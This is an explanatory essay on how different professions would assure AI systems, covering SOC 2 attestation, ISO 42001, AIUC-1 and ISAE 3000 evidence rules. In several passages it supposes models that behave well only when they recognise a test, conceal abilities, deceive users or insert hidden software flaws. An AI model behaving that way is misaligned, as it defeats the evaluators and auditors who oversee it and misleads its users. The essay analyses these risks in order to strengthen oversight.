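# How the profession that defines AI assurance shapes what it can find: accountants, actuaries, clinicians and engineers

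## What is assurance, and which professions offer it for AI?

Assurance is an outside party's conclusion, based on evidence, about whether something meets stated criteria. It is written for people who cannot check for themselves. The most familiar kind is the audit of a company's accounts. Since mid-2025 the large accounting firms have also been selling formal assurance on artificial intelligence, mostly to businesses that put AI into their products or buy it from someone else. It is much less clear whether the same methods would work on frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. What assurance finds also depends a good deal on who does the work. Accountants, actuaries, clinicians and engineers all vouch for things other people cannot check, but they look for different faults because they learned to do it on different problems.

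### Three parties and a checklist

Suppose a seller advertises a used car as roadworthy. The buyer knows nothing about engines, so a mechanic with no stake in the sale examines the car against a checklist and signs a report. The seller is the responsible party, the mechanic is the assurer (accountants say "practitioner") and the buyer is the user. The car's condition is the subject matter. The checklist contains the criteria, which are the written benchmarks for judging the car, and the signed report gives the conclusion. Without the checklist, two mechanics could disagree about whether the car was roadworthy without either being wrong.

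ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, treats this three-party relationship as one of five required elements of an assurance engagement. Either the seller or the buyer may hire the mechanic, who must demonstrate independence in both cases. The assurer need not know the users by name but should be able to picture a typical one in order to judge whether the criteria suit them. A mechanic can easily picture a typical car buyer, but the readers of a report on a frontier AI company might be corporate customers, an insurer, a government or the general public, who would probably choose different criteria.

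Most of this vocabulary comes from ISAE 3000, the international accounting profession's general standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. Britain's version, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (UK) 3000 (July 2020)* (2020), sets out two levels of confidence, neither of which is a guarantee. For reasonable assurance, the assurer cuts the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level" and gives a positive opinion, such as that the car meets the checklist. A mechanic who puts the car on a ramp and takes the wheels off can offer this. For limited assurance, the assurer does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything turned up to suggest that the claim is materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to matter. This is all a mechanic can offer after walking round the car and asking the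 seller some questions.

The same standard separates engagements by who does the measuring. In a direct engagement the assurance provider measures the subject, while in an attestation engagement another party measures it and the provider checks the result. Accountants characteristically offer attestation, in the form of a signed report on a claim made by a company's management. The standard does not cover consulting, even when the same firm does it for the same client.

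Certification, inspection and evaluation are related to these terms but differ from them. Certification is a body's decision that a product or management system conforms to a published standard, and it usually comes with a certificate that expires. An inspection is an examination of a particular thing or place on a particular day, such as a car's annual roadworthiness test. In AI, an evaluation is a direct test of a model's capabilities or behaviour, in which testers set the model tasks and record what it does. Evaluation results can serve as evidence for assurance, but somebody independent still has to weigh them against criteria and write a conclusion that others can rely on.

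Policy documents on AI seldom make these distinctions. In 2025, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, surveyed such documents. *AI assessments* lists "assurance", "audits", "benchmark testing", "certification" and "verifications" among the terms that writers use interchangeably, and some people apply "audit" even to investigative journalism. ACCA and EY sort the practices into governance assessments, which check whether a company has suitable policies, processes and people; conformity assessments, which check whether a system complies with a law or standard; and performance assessments, which measure how accurate, reliable or fair a system is. They acknowledge that the categories overlap.

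### Four professions and the problems they grew from

Accountants began auditing large industrial companies because investors had handed their money to professional managers and could not watch how it was used. Mökander (2023) recounts in *Auditing of AI* that the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act in 1844, which required directors to give investors audited financial statements, and that the first public accountancy bodies formed soon afterwards. From the 1980s, well before anyone asked them about AI, auditors went beyond checking past transactions and began assessing the processes by which a company manages its risks. In the United States, state boards license certified public accountants (CPAs). In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council sets and enforces audit standards.

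Actuaries help keep insurers solvent. A life insurer collects premiums against claims that may fall due decades later, so it can become insolvent long before it runs out of cash. Actuaries estimate how likely the claims are and how much money the insurer must hold. Professional institutes examine and admit them, and in Britain the Financial Reporting Council sets technical standards for both actuaries and accountants. The insurance trade's most visible move into AI assurance is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy). Its standard, AIUC-1, includes technical testing. The company developed it with a law firm, a cloud-security association, the research organisation MITRE and a consortium of corporate security chiefs, so for now the actuarial element may lie more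 in the willingness to insure than in data on past losses.

For clinicians, the problem was treatments that harmed people. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the US Congress in 1962 required drug makers to show through controlled studies that a drug is effective as well as safe. State boards in the United States and the General Medical Council in Britain license doctors, while separate regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, decide which drugs and devices may be sold. Regulators also review diagnostic AI software as a medical device, and clinical researchers run trials that compare patients' results with and without it.

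Engineering assurance grew out of machine failures and workplace injuries. Mökander traces safety audits to nineteenth-century Britain, where workers formed unions and demanded better conditions, and audits became one way to hold employers to account. A safety auditor checks whether a business follows its own policies and the law. American states license professional engineers and Britain's Engineering Council registers chartered ones, though most people who write software hold neither title. Safety engineers have begun to adapt the safety case for AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

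### The accountants' claim

Of the four professions, accountants have made the most explicit bid to provide AI assurance. Their fullest case is *Closing the AI trust gap*, a 2025 paper from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and CPA Canada. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the paper defines AI assurance much as ISAE 3000 would: a practitioner designs procedures with risk and materiality in mind, gathers sufficient appropriate evidence, and expresses an opinion in a report. The paper notes that technology consultancies and internal audit teams also sell or perform "assurance", possibly without following the same professional standards, and concludes that CPAs are "uniquely positioned" to do the work.

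The supporting argument relies mostly on precedent. In CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), co-author Melissa Robertson points to the profession's established processes, standards and regulation, and to technology that accountants already examine, such as payroll platforms and cloud storage. The model for that work is the family of reports that includes SOC 2, an American accountants' report on a service company's controls over security and related matters. The reasoning is that accountants can vouch for an AI system without being able to build one, just as they can vouch for a cloud provider without being able to build a data centre.

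All this depends on assurance being a skill of its own. The Financial Reporting Council's standard defines assurance skills as "distinct from expertise in the underlying subject matter". The idea has some merit, since ISAE 3000 already supports engagements on sustainability and regulatory compliance, where the accountant need not be a climate scientist or a lawyer and can bring in specialists. The AICPA and CPA Canada paper likewise says some CPA-led teams are likely to need data scientists or AI engineers.

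The paper also identifies two serious difficulties. The first is a shortage of suitable criteria. Users want AI systems to be explainable and fair, but until somebody defines those words for a given case, readers can interpret the same conclusion differently. ACCA and EY go a little further and say that vague criteria may sometimes make it difficult to provide assurance at all. The second difficulty is that AI systems change, so evidence about a system in March may no longer describe it in September. The paper suggests that assurance cover a set period, perhaps six months or a year, and that the responsible party choose its length.

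The large accounting firms are already expanding into AI assurance, although questions about it remain open. PwC (2025) launched "Assurance for AI" in June 2025 and called it the first solution of its kind. That September, KPMG announced services ranging from hands-on statistical testing of models to formal attestation against frameworks including SOC (Bramwell, 2025, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*). PwC Canada (2026) introduced a certification service based on ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Deloitte expanded its range in August 2026, and *Deloitte rolls out new AI controls and assurance offering for enterprise use* (Umesh, 2026) quotes its US assurance leader, Frank Milano, on the value of "assessing what their AI actually does". By November 2026, EY's assurance practice was advising directors on the voluntary agreement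 that frontier AI companies had signed that September (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*).

### Competition for the work, and what auditing does to the audited

The sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) offers a way to interpret this activity. Abbott argued that the main thing to study about professions is how they compete. Earlier scholars had mostly studied them one at a time, tracing how each acquired its schools, licences and ethics codes. In his account, each profession holds a jurisdiction, a field of work that it controls outright or shares on some terms with others, and the boundaries are always in dispute. When a jurisdiction falls vacant, because its holder has lost control of it or because the work is new, an existing profession may move in. Abstract knowledge makes this possible, because a group whose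 knowledge is general enough can redescribe an unfamiliar problem as one of its own.

AI assurance looks like a new, vacant jurisdiction, and "assurance skills" that work on any subject matter are about as abstract as professional knowledge gets. Near its end, the AICPA and CPA Canada paper recommends that CPAs help shape the criteria for AI assurance. Abbott's theory suggests why this matters, since whoever writes the criteria largely decides whose skills the work requires. An accountant can do the job if the criteria require documented approvals, but needs help if they require a bound on how often a model deceives its users.

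Abbott's theory can identify where professions compete but cannot predict how those contests end, as a later review of the book, also titled *The system of professions*, fairly points out. In AI assurance, the boundaries between professions are currently unclear. In August 2026 KPMG (2026), an accounting firm that sells AI assurance, announced that one of its own AI agent platforms had been certified under AIUC-1, an insurance company's standard. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests, on matters such as invented answers and malicious instructions hidden in the input.

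Competition of this sort affects more than the firms if Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics (LSE), is right that audits change what they examine. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999; first published 1997) argued that political demands for accountability had exceeded what audits can deliver, and that audits impose their own values on the organisations that undergo them, often with damaging results. According to the LSE's summary of the research, organisations were adopting quantitative performance measures to become "auditable". Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification", whose main product is comfort.

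By Power's reasoning, an AI company that wants a clean report has reason to put its effort into forms. An auditor can easily confirm that a named manager signed a release form, but would find it far harder to learn whether a model conceals some of its abilities. Over the years, the company may come to think of safety as what the forms record. Power's thesis does not prove that this will happen at any particular company, and release forms do sometimes stop bad releases. Mökander also draws a kinder lesson from Power's book, that regular and transparent procedures can build trust between parties whose interests conflict.

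### Controls and models

A control is a procedure that a company runs to prevent, detect or correct a problem, such as requiring sign-off before it releases a model. Controls-based attestation is attestation that a company's controls are suitably designed and, in some reports, that they worked over a period. PwC UK's (2025) formal independent assurance covers "relevant AI controls", while a separate advisory service tests and validates the AI itself. In the United States, PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* refers more broadly to how AI systems perform against recognised criteria, but its questions for prospective clients are largely about controls and risk management. The big firms do test models, so an outside reader needs to know whether the signed opinion covers the test results or the company's procedures.

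Model-level risk comes from what a model can do or tends to do, not from how the company around it is run. For example, a model might behave well only when it recognises a test, or a new version might be far more capable than its developers had planned for. Mökander's review separates technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs and capabilities, from process-oriented audits, which examine the provider's governance and quality management. It finds that researchers in the two groups rarely talk to each other. A provider may do well in a process-oriented audit even though its model has a dangerous flaw.

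Looking at the organisation first is still reasonable. Mökander cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson for the finding that most accidents in engineered systems stem from flawed requirements or mishandling rather than a broken component. A control can also be a model test. If a company's rules require it to check every new model for deceptive behaviour, an auditor can confirm that the check took place, but the auditor's opinion is then only as reliable as the check. The question is whether an audit of a company's controls can reveal risks in the model itself and, where it cannot, whether the methods of actuaries, clinicians or engineers would do better.

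## How does an accountant's attestation of an AI company work?

The SOC 2 is probably the accountant's report that AI companies most often show their business customers. OpenAI has one for the first half of 2025, covering its API and the business and education versions of ChatGPT. A SOC 2 uses the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and a company adds the others according to what it promises customers (Fitzgerald, *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). OpenAI's report covered every category except processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. That category is probably the most relevant of the five to whether a model's answers are right.

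### From management's description to a signed opinion

In a SOC 2 engagement, the company's management first writes a description of the system, covering what the service does, the software and people behind it, the controls, and the commitments made to customers. Management then signs an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls suitable. The report on OneTrust, which sells privacy and compliance software, shows how much this leaves to management. OneTrust selected the categories the audit would cover, identified the risks, wrote the controls and supplied the commitments, such as keeping the service available 99.95% of each month and telling customers promptly about a security breach. Its auditor, Schellman, then examined whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that OneTrust would keep those commitments.

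This is normal for attestation, but it means a company that promises less has less to prove. The main safeguard is a second set of benchmarks, the description criteria, which limit what management can leave out of its description of the system.

The auditor first assesses each control's design, meaning whether it would do its job if everyone followed it as written. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on design alone, as of a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls actually operated over a period. That period was three months in OneMeta's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025), six months at OpenAI and a year at OneTrust.

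Auditors can test a control in four ways. They can ask the people who run it (enquiry), watch them do it (observation), read the records it produces (inspection), or repeat it themselves and compare the results (reperformance). Enquiry is the weakest, and auditors are not allowed to rely on it alone to conclude that a control worked. When a control operates thousands of times a year, they usually test a sample.

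When a test turns up a failure, the auditor lists it in the report as an exception. The opinion can still be clean, because the controls only have to work "in all material respects". Schellman's report on OneTrust, for example, gives a clean opinion but refers to the company's response to "exceptions noted", a response Schellman did not examine. If the failures are serious enough, the auditor qualifies the opinion (the controls worked, except for these) or gives an adverse one.

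In its final opinion on OneTrust, Schellman concluded that the description met the description criteria, that the controls were suitably designed, and that they operated effectively from October 2024 to September 2025. Schellman restricted the report's use to OneTrust, its customers and business partners, their own auditors, and regulators, all of whom must know enough about internal control to understand it. Anyone else reads it at their "sole and exclusive risk". This restriction is reasonable enough for a cloud service, because the people exposed to the risk are mostly customers. But a frontier AI company can also harm people who have never bought anything from it, and a SOC 2 report is not intended for them. A shorter version called SOC 3 is open to the public but omits the detailed tests.

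### What the auditor would inspect before a model release

Suppose a frontier AI company's description includes a control that bars anyone from releasing a model until the head of safety has approved its evaluation report. In the current criteria, this control would fit best under change management, which covers how a company authorises, tests and approves changes to its systems.

At the design stage, the auditor would want to know what counts as a release, including whether the term covers a new version of an old model, a preview for a few customers, or use by the company's own staff. The auditor would also ask whether the head of safety answers to the executive who wants to launch, whether an engineer can deploy a model without the approval, and what the evaluation report must contain. If the answers are vague, the control could fail before anyone examines a release. A good auditor may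 do the most for safety at this stage, because vague rules are easy for an outsider to spot and take relatively little effort to fix.

Next comes operation. The auditor needs a complete list of the year's releases, preferably from the logs of the deployment software, since a list from the safety team would miss any release that bypassed the safety team. Say the logs show fourteen. With so few, the auditor can check them all:

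| Method | What the auditor does | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | Interviews the head of safety and the release engineers | How they understand the rule, and whether their accounts agree |
| Observation | Watches an engineer try to deploy an unapproved model | Whether the software blocks it on that occasion |
| Inspection | Compares the dates of approval and release, and the version tested with the version shipped | Whether approval came first and applied to the right model |
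| Reperformance | Applies the company's written release rule to the scores in the evaluation report | Whether the rule leads to the same decision |

To reperform the control, which here is the approval, the auditor ordinarily repeats the steps of the approval and accepts the scores without rerunning the evaluation. An auditor who doubts the scores could ask for the raw results or a fresh run of the test, but that is a larger job, and most audit teams would need outside help to do it.

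Suppose one of the fourteen models went live on a Friday, but its approval is dated the following Monday. The auditor lists this as an exception. Management replies that the head of safety agreed by telephone on Friday morning. The auditor might well still issue a clean opinion with one late signature in fourteen, especially if the evaluation itself was finished on time.

The opinion would then support the modest conclusion that, during the year, the company had a suitable approval step before its releases and used it. This is useful because competition gives the company a strong incentive to skip that step. But the opinion would not cover whether the evaluations were good or the models were safe. It would not even establish that the models passed, since the control requires only approval, and the head of safety can approve a report full of worrying results. If a model recognised the evaluation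 and behaved well only while it lasted, all fourteen files could still be in order, without any mistake by the auditor.

A stricter control, such as a limit on how often the model deceives its users in an outside tester's tests, would help a little. The auditor could confirm that the reported figure was below the limit, but would still rely on the tester for that figure.

A real report shows the same division. METR is a nonprofit with about 30 staff that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, and the audit firm Insight Assurance examined the platform on which it runs those tests. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* gives a clean opinion on the design of METR's security controls as of 1 August 2025. METR's listed commitments cover matters such as access rights, encryption and penetration tests (simulated attacks on its own systems). An AI developer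 about to give METR an unreleased model has good reason to want this report, because METR classifies even the existence of such models as sensitive data. The report does not cover whether METR's evaluations measure what they are supposed to measure, and neither METR nor Insight Assurance offered it for that purpose.

The gap can be wider for the many companies that sell AI products built on a model rented from a frontier developer. SOC 2 allows a company to name an outside supplier, list the kinds of controls it assumes the supplier has, and leave the supplier out of the examination. OneTrust did this with its cloud host and METR did it with Amazon Web Services. A company that treated its model provider the same way could receive a clean opinion on its own product that covers neither the model nor the provider's controls. The provider may have its own SOC 2 report, but that report would also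 be about controls.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

Two other schemes compete with SOC 2 or, increasingly, are used alongside it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews it uses to manage its AI. A certification body first reads the documents and then checks whether the organisation follows them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance visit each year. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, including what their auditors must know about AI.

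National accreditation bodies examine the firms that certify companies to ISO standards, whereas the CPA firms that issue SOC 2 reports answer to state licensing boards and the profession's own peer review. The same firms often hold both kinds of credential. The accounting and advisory firm Aprio gained its accreditation in July 2026, according to O'Bannon (2026), in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*. Schellman was the first ISO 42001 certifier accredited by ANAB, an American accreditation body. It concedes that the SOC 2 criteria were not designed to cover AI risks in full and recommends ISO 42001 as the more comprehensive option. Schellman sells both, so its concession about SOC 2 is perhaps stronger evidence than its recommendation.

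ISO 42001 covers AI more comprehensively than SOC 2, but certification doesn't involve examining the model any more directly. An organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the standard's requirements, and the certifier checks that it manages AI accordingly. Readers also see less, because an ISO certificate is usually a page or two stating the scope, while a SOC 2 Type 2 report lists each test and its result.

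AIUC-1 goes further towards testing the AI itself. AIUC, which launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding (Fortune, 2025), presents it as a kind of SOC 2 for AI agents. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls in six areas, from security to effects on society, and covers agent-specific risks such as prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the input) and unauthorised actions. AIUC grants the certificate, but an authorised auditor does the assessment. Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026).

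Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to accounting firms for use in audits, was an early customer. Fieldguide (2026) announced in May that its agents had passed an assessment by Schellman. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* adds that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, and that testing is repeated at least quarterly. This is a clear improvement on a single examination of the paperwork for an agent whose underlying model may change several times a year.

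The tests still have limits. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the scenarios come from real-world incidents, so they should be best at catching failures that have already happened. They also apply to one product, including its filters and permissions. A good result shows that this agent withstood these attacks, but it is much weaker evidence about the same model in another product, or about a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The number of tests means little unless the reader knows how hard they were and what counted as a pass.

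| | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls over a system that management describes | An organisation's management of its AI | An AI agent and the controls around it |
| Author of the criteria | AICPA | ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | AIUC, with outside partners |
| Assurer | Licensed CPA firm | Certification body | Auditor authorised by AIUC |
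| Result | Signed opinion, with tests and exceptions | Certificate, normally for three years | Certificate, with tests at least quarterly |
| Direct tests of AI behaviour | Not normally | Not normally | Yes, on the agent |

A company can hold all three credentials, as Fieldguide did when it added AIUC-1 to its ISO 42001 certificate and SOC 2 Type 2 report. Sensiba, a firm provisionally accredited as an AIUC-1 auditor, encourages clients to pursue ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 in parallel because the controls overlap, with ISO 42001 covering high-level governance and AIUC-1 covering the security of the agents. A customer might assume that three credentials mean three independent checks, even though one firm may have reviewed much of the same evidence for each.

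### The AICPA's proposals of autumn 2026

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint certification with AIUC. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The certification is still in a pilot phase, and the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, gives early 2027 as the expected date for a full launch.

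On paper, SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other well. SOC 2 would cover the company's controls over a period, and AIUC-1 would add repeated test attacks on the agent. The phrase "business risk" also indicates that the certificate is for businesses that deploy agents. Such a business will mainly worry about leaked data, invented answers and unauthorised payments. Whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon matters to everybody, but it may not rank high among the business's own risks.

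Later the same month, the AICPA published an exposure draft of new Trust Services Criteria, which is open for public comment until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA adopts the criteria, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027, with early adoption allowed. Fitzgerald, who writes for a company that sells compliance software, calls the draft the first substantive rewrite since 2017. It cuts the number of criteria from 61 to 50, mostly by merging those on security, which fall from 33 to 20. Change management grows from one criterion to three, so accountants would probably examine the release control in the example above more closely.

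The draft adds AI to the "points of focus", which are notes under each criterion on what an auditor may consider, rather than creating a separate criterion for it. According to Umesh's *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026), the list covers AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (tampering with the data that a model learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data and risks from automated decisions. Fitzgerald cites one count that found AI language under 17 of the 50 criteria. Auditors would also consider whether staff use AI tools that the company has not approved, and whether the company evaluates the outside models and software components on which its service depends. Evaluating outside models is directly relevant to the problem of the rented model, but the customer still runs that control.

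Neither deception nor dangerous capabilities appear on that list. "Model monitoring" is broad enough to include them, and a conscientious auditor might read it that way. But Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the existing criteria, a company's controls need not address every point of focus, provided that the company and its auditor judge the criterion itself to be materially met. Fitzgerald finds the same approach in the new draft, which also notes that guidance on applying the criteria to AI is still in development. Two auditors could therefore do quite different amounts of work under the same new wording.

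In November the AICPA also proposed changes to the description criteria, as O'Bannon reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). These changes may matter as much as the other draft, because the criteria determine what management must disclose before testing starts. For an AI company, demanding criteria would require management to name the models in the service, state when they changed during the period, and identify who evaluated them. A reader could then at least tell which models the controls had governed.

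### Does the accounting framework need only new content?

Defenders of the accountants' approach can fairly reply that most of these complaints concern SOC 2, one product built on a more general framework. ISAE 3000 is deliberately neutral about subject matter. Schellman followed it, alongside the American standards, when examining OneTrust, and an engagement on how often a model lies could in principle follow it too.

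ISAE 3000 allows direct engagements, so an accounting firm could go beyond reviewing documents, run its own deception tests and report the results. If it brings in an expert to run them, the standard requires the firm to evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, understand the field well enough to set the scope of the work, and judge whether the work is adequate for the purpose. The firm remains fully responsible for the conclusion, even if an expert ran the tests.

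Financial auditors already rely on specialists in this way. A large company's accounts may include a pension liability that stretches over sixty years, which the audit partner usually could not calculate. An actuary calculates it, and the partner checks the data, questions the assumptions and signs. Defenders can add that accountants may get access more easily. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* observes that AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software. An assurance contract is one established way to get that access under a duty of confidentiality.

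The profession can also point out that it updates its rules. Besides the SOC 2 drafts, the AICPA (2026) announced in February that its Auditing Standards Board would seek comment on changes to the attestation standards, partly to deal with sustainability and other emerging subjects. On this view, the framework is sound, and AI assurance lacks good criteria and enough technical staff, which it can get with time and money.

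The argument largely succeeds as a defence of ISAE 3000, since nothing in the standard prevents a firm from testing models, but the word "only" is a problem.

For SOC 2, an AICPA working group is responsible for writing better criteria. *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (Boritz, Bagranoff and colleagues, 2025) lists the group's chair as a partner at Eisner Advisory Group and a retired chair as coming from EY. Practitioners are useful in this role because they know which criteria auditors can apply, but they also understandably prefer criteria that their own staff can test. Public comment partly corrects for this preference, since AI researchers can object to the draft before the January deadline. The deal with AIUC also helps by bringing in technical tests from outside the accounting profession, though it could be seen as an admission that the profession's own criteria were not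 enough.

Even a more diverse committee could not write reliable criteria for every claim an AI company makes. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be reliable, which means that different assurers using them in similar circumstances should reach reasonably consistent results. That is easy for a claim of 99.95% uptime but not possible for the claim that a model does not deceive its users, at least until researchers agree on what counts as deception, which situations to test and how to tell whether the model is behaving normally. A committee can write down a measurement method only once one exists. Under ISAE 3000, an assurer without suitable criteria should decline the work.

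The pension comparison is also limited, because AI evaluation offers an accountant much less to check the work against. An audit partner can judge an actuary's work partly by comparing it with published mortality tables, professional standards, other companies' assumptions and decades of actual pension payments. Even a partner who could not do the calculation can notice that the assumed life expectancy is far too low. An accountant can confirm that an AI evaluator is qualified and independent, ran the tests described and reported the results correctly, but will find it much harder to see that the tests were too easy or that a capable model would have recognised them as tests.

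ISAE 3000 partly addresses this problem. It requires the partner in charge to know enough about the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion, which takes more knowledge than choosing an expert to hire. Firms seem aware of this, and KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* lists the engagement team's competence among the issues that AI raises for SOC examinations. A firm could meet the requirement by training partners in machine learning, commissioning a second expert to challenge the first, or limiting the engagement to matters the partner already understands. The last option is the cheapest, and a partner who bears full responsibility for the opinion has good reason to choose it. If many do, firms may issue plenty of opinions on release approvals and few on models, even though the standard permits both.

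One solution is for someone other than an accountant to sign the opinion. In the United States only a CPA firm can issue a SOC 2 report, but practitioners from other professions can use ISAE 3000 if their ethical and quality-control rules are at least as demanding as those for accountants. An engineering body with such rules could, in principle, use the standard to give an opinion on a model's behaviour and bring in accountants to check the company's records.

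## What does each profession accept as evidence?

Suppose an AI company claims that its newest coding model, an AI model that writes and edits programs, "will not insert hidden flaws into software". A hidden flaw might be a line that looks like an ordinary oversight but lets an attacker skip the login check. The model could insert one by mistake, because an attacker has manipulated it, or because of a tendency it picked up in training. Customers cannot easily check the claim, because the model writes code much faster than their staff can read it. An accountant, an actuary, a clinician and an engineer could each investigate it, but they would begin differently.

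### Where the evidence comes from

Accountants look for "sufficient appropriate" evidence for management's assertions. *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC)'s British version of the international standard, defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality, which depends on relevance and reliability. More evidence may not make up for poor quality. The standard covers audits of financial statements, but ISAE 3000 applies the same test to other subjects.

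The auditing standard gives rules of thumb for ranking evidence by reliability. Evidence from an independent source outside the company is better than evidence from inside it, and internal evidence is better if the company's controls over it work. What auditors see themselves is better than what they hear about, documents are better than conversations, and originals are better than copies. All of these rules have exceptions. For example, an outside source may be independent but know nothing about the subject.

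For the coding model, the weakest evidence would be what the head of safety says in a meeting. The company's written evaluation report would rank higher, and the raw test logs higher still if the auditor took them directly from the system. A report from an outside laboratory that knows the field might rank highest. The company's own evaluation team would count as a "management's expert", and under the FRC standard auditors cannot ordinarily treat an expert employed by the company as more objective than its other employees.

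Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, apply a similar idea to frontier AI companies. They propose four levels of assurance, and at each higher level the auditor relies less on the company's word. At the top level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Relevance is harder to judge than reliability. The FRC standard gives the example of a company suspected of understating its debts. Auditors learn little by testing the debts in its ledger, because the missing ones are not there, so they look at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. Similarly, a developer's register of known flaws is poor evidence about hidden ones. An auditor would learn more by tracing the security fixes that customers issued months later back to the code the model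 wrote. This way of looking for omissions may be the most useful habit accountants could bring to AI assurance, and it takes little knowledge of machine learning.

The standard also warns that people may perform a procedure differently when an auditor is watching, and some models likewise behave differently under test.

These rules are due to change. In August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, proposed revising three of them, including the one on evidence (IAASB, 2026). The new text would update the definition of audit evidence and strengthen the requirements on relevance and reliability (IAASB, *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026). The board chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, so the revision is unlikely to give auditors guidance on how to weigh an AI evaluation.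 Comments close on 15 December 2026, and the board has scheduled the final standards for the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

### Experience and ranges

An actuary would probably find it odd to claim that a model "will not" insert flaws, because that means a rate of exactly zero. The actuary would rather estimate how often the model does so and how much the flaws cost.

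An actuary first chooses data, such as the number of security incidents that investigators have traced to code from the model or its predecessors, and the number of tasks those models performed. *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 23* (Actuarial Standards Board, 2016), one of two standards that govern most of this work in the United States, tells actuaries to consider whether data are current, consistent and sufficient. It requires a review of the data's "obvious characteristics", which is less than an audit, and does not require the actuary to check whether someone has falsified the data or made them intentionally misleading. That division of labour is reasonable when an insurer supplies its own claims records. It is riskier when the incident counts come from a developer that wants a good result, and an accountant would be more suspicious of those counts.

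The actuary builds a forecast. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, on modelling, lists what an actuary should consider when setting assumptions: first actual experience, then suitably adjusted experience from elsewhere in the industry, and then expectations about the future. The actuary also varies the main assumptions to see whether the results change as expected.

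The most valuable step is to compare the forecast with what happened. An actuary might build the forecast from incidents up to the end of 2025 and set aside those from the first half of 2026. If it predicts 20 incidents for those six months and the records show 60, something is wrong. Actuaries call the reserved figures hold-out data and use them to guard against overfitting, which happens when a forecast matches the old data so closely that it predicts new data badly.

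An actuary usually gives the answer as a range, perhaps between 3 and 40 serious flaws per million tasks. If the data are weak, the actuary can widen the range and explain why. If they are unusable, the actuary can look for other data, do only part of the job, or decline it. An insurer can use even a wide range to set a premium or a limit on cover, though it may disappoint a customer who wanted a yes or no.

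### A trial of the coding model

Clinicians would want a comparison with human programmers. Three flaws in a thousand jobs could be a bad result or a very good one, depending on how people would have done on the same jobs.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) describes randomised controlled trials as the gold standard for showing that a treatment is safe and works. A trial of an AI model might randomly assign half of 2,000 programming jobs to the model and half to human programmers. Reviewers who do not know who wrote what would count the exploitable flaws found within 90 days. The researchers would register the outcome and the method of analysis before starting, so that they could not pick the most flattering measure afterwards.

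Their guideline, CONSORT-AI, adds 14 items to the 25-item checklist for reporting ordinary trials. Researchers should state which version of the algorithm they tested, which inputs they accepted or excluded, how people worked with the AI, and what they found when they analysed its errors. The checklist makes a bad trial easier to spot, though it doesn't improve the trial itself. A later review of 65 trials, *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, found that the median report met 90% of the guideline. But researchers often left out the algorithm's version and a reference to the study protocol, among other items. Without those two, a reader of the coding trial could not tell which model the result applied to or whether the researchers had stuck to their plan.

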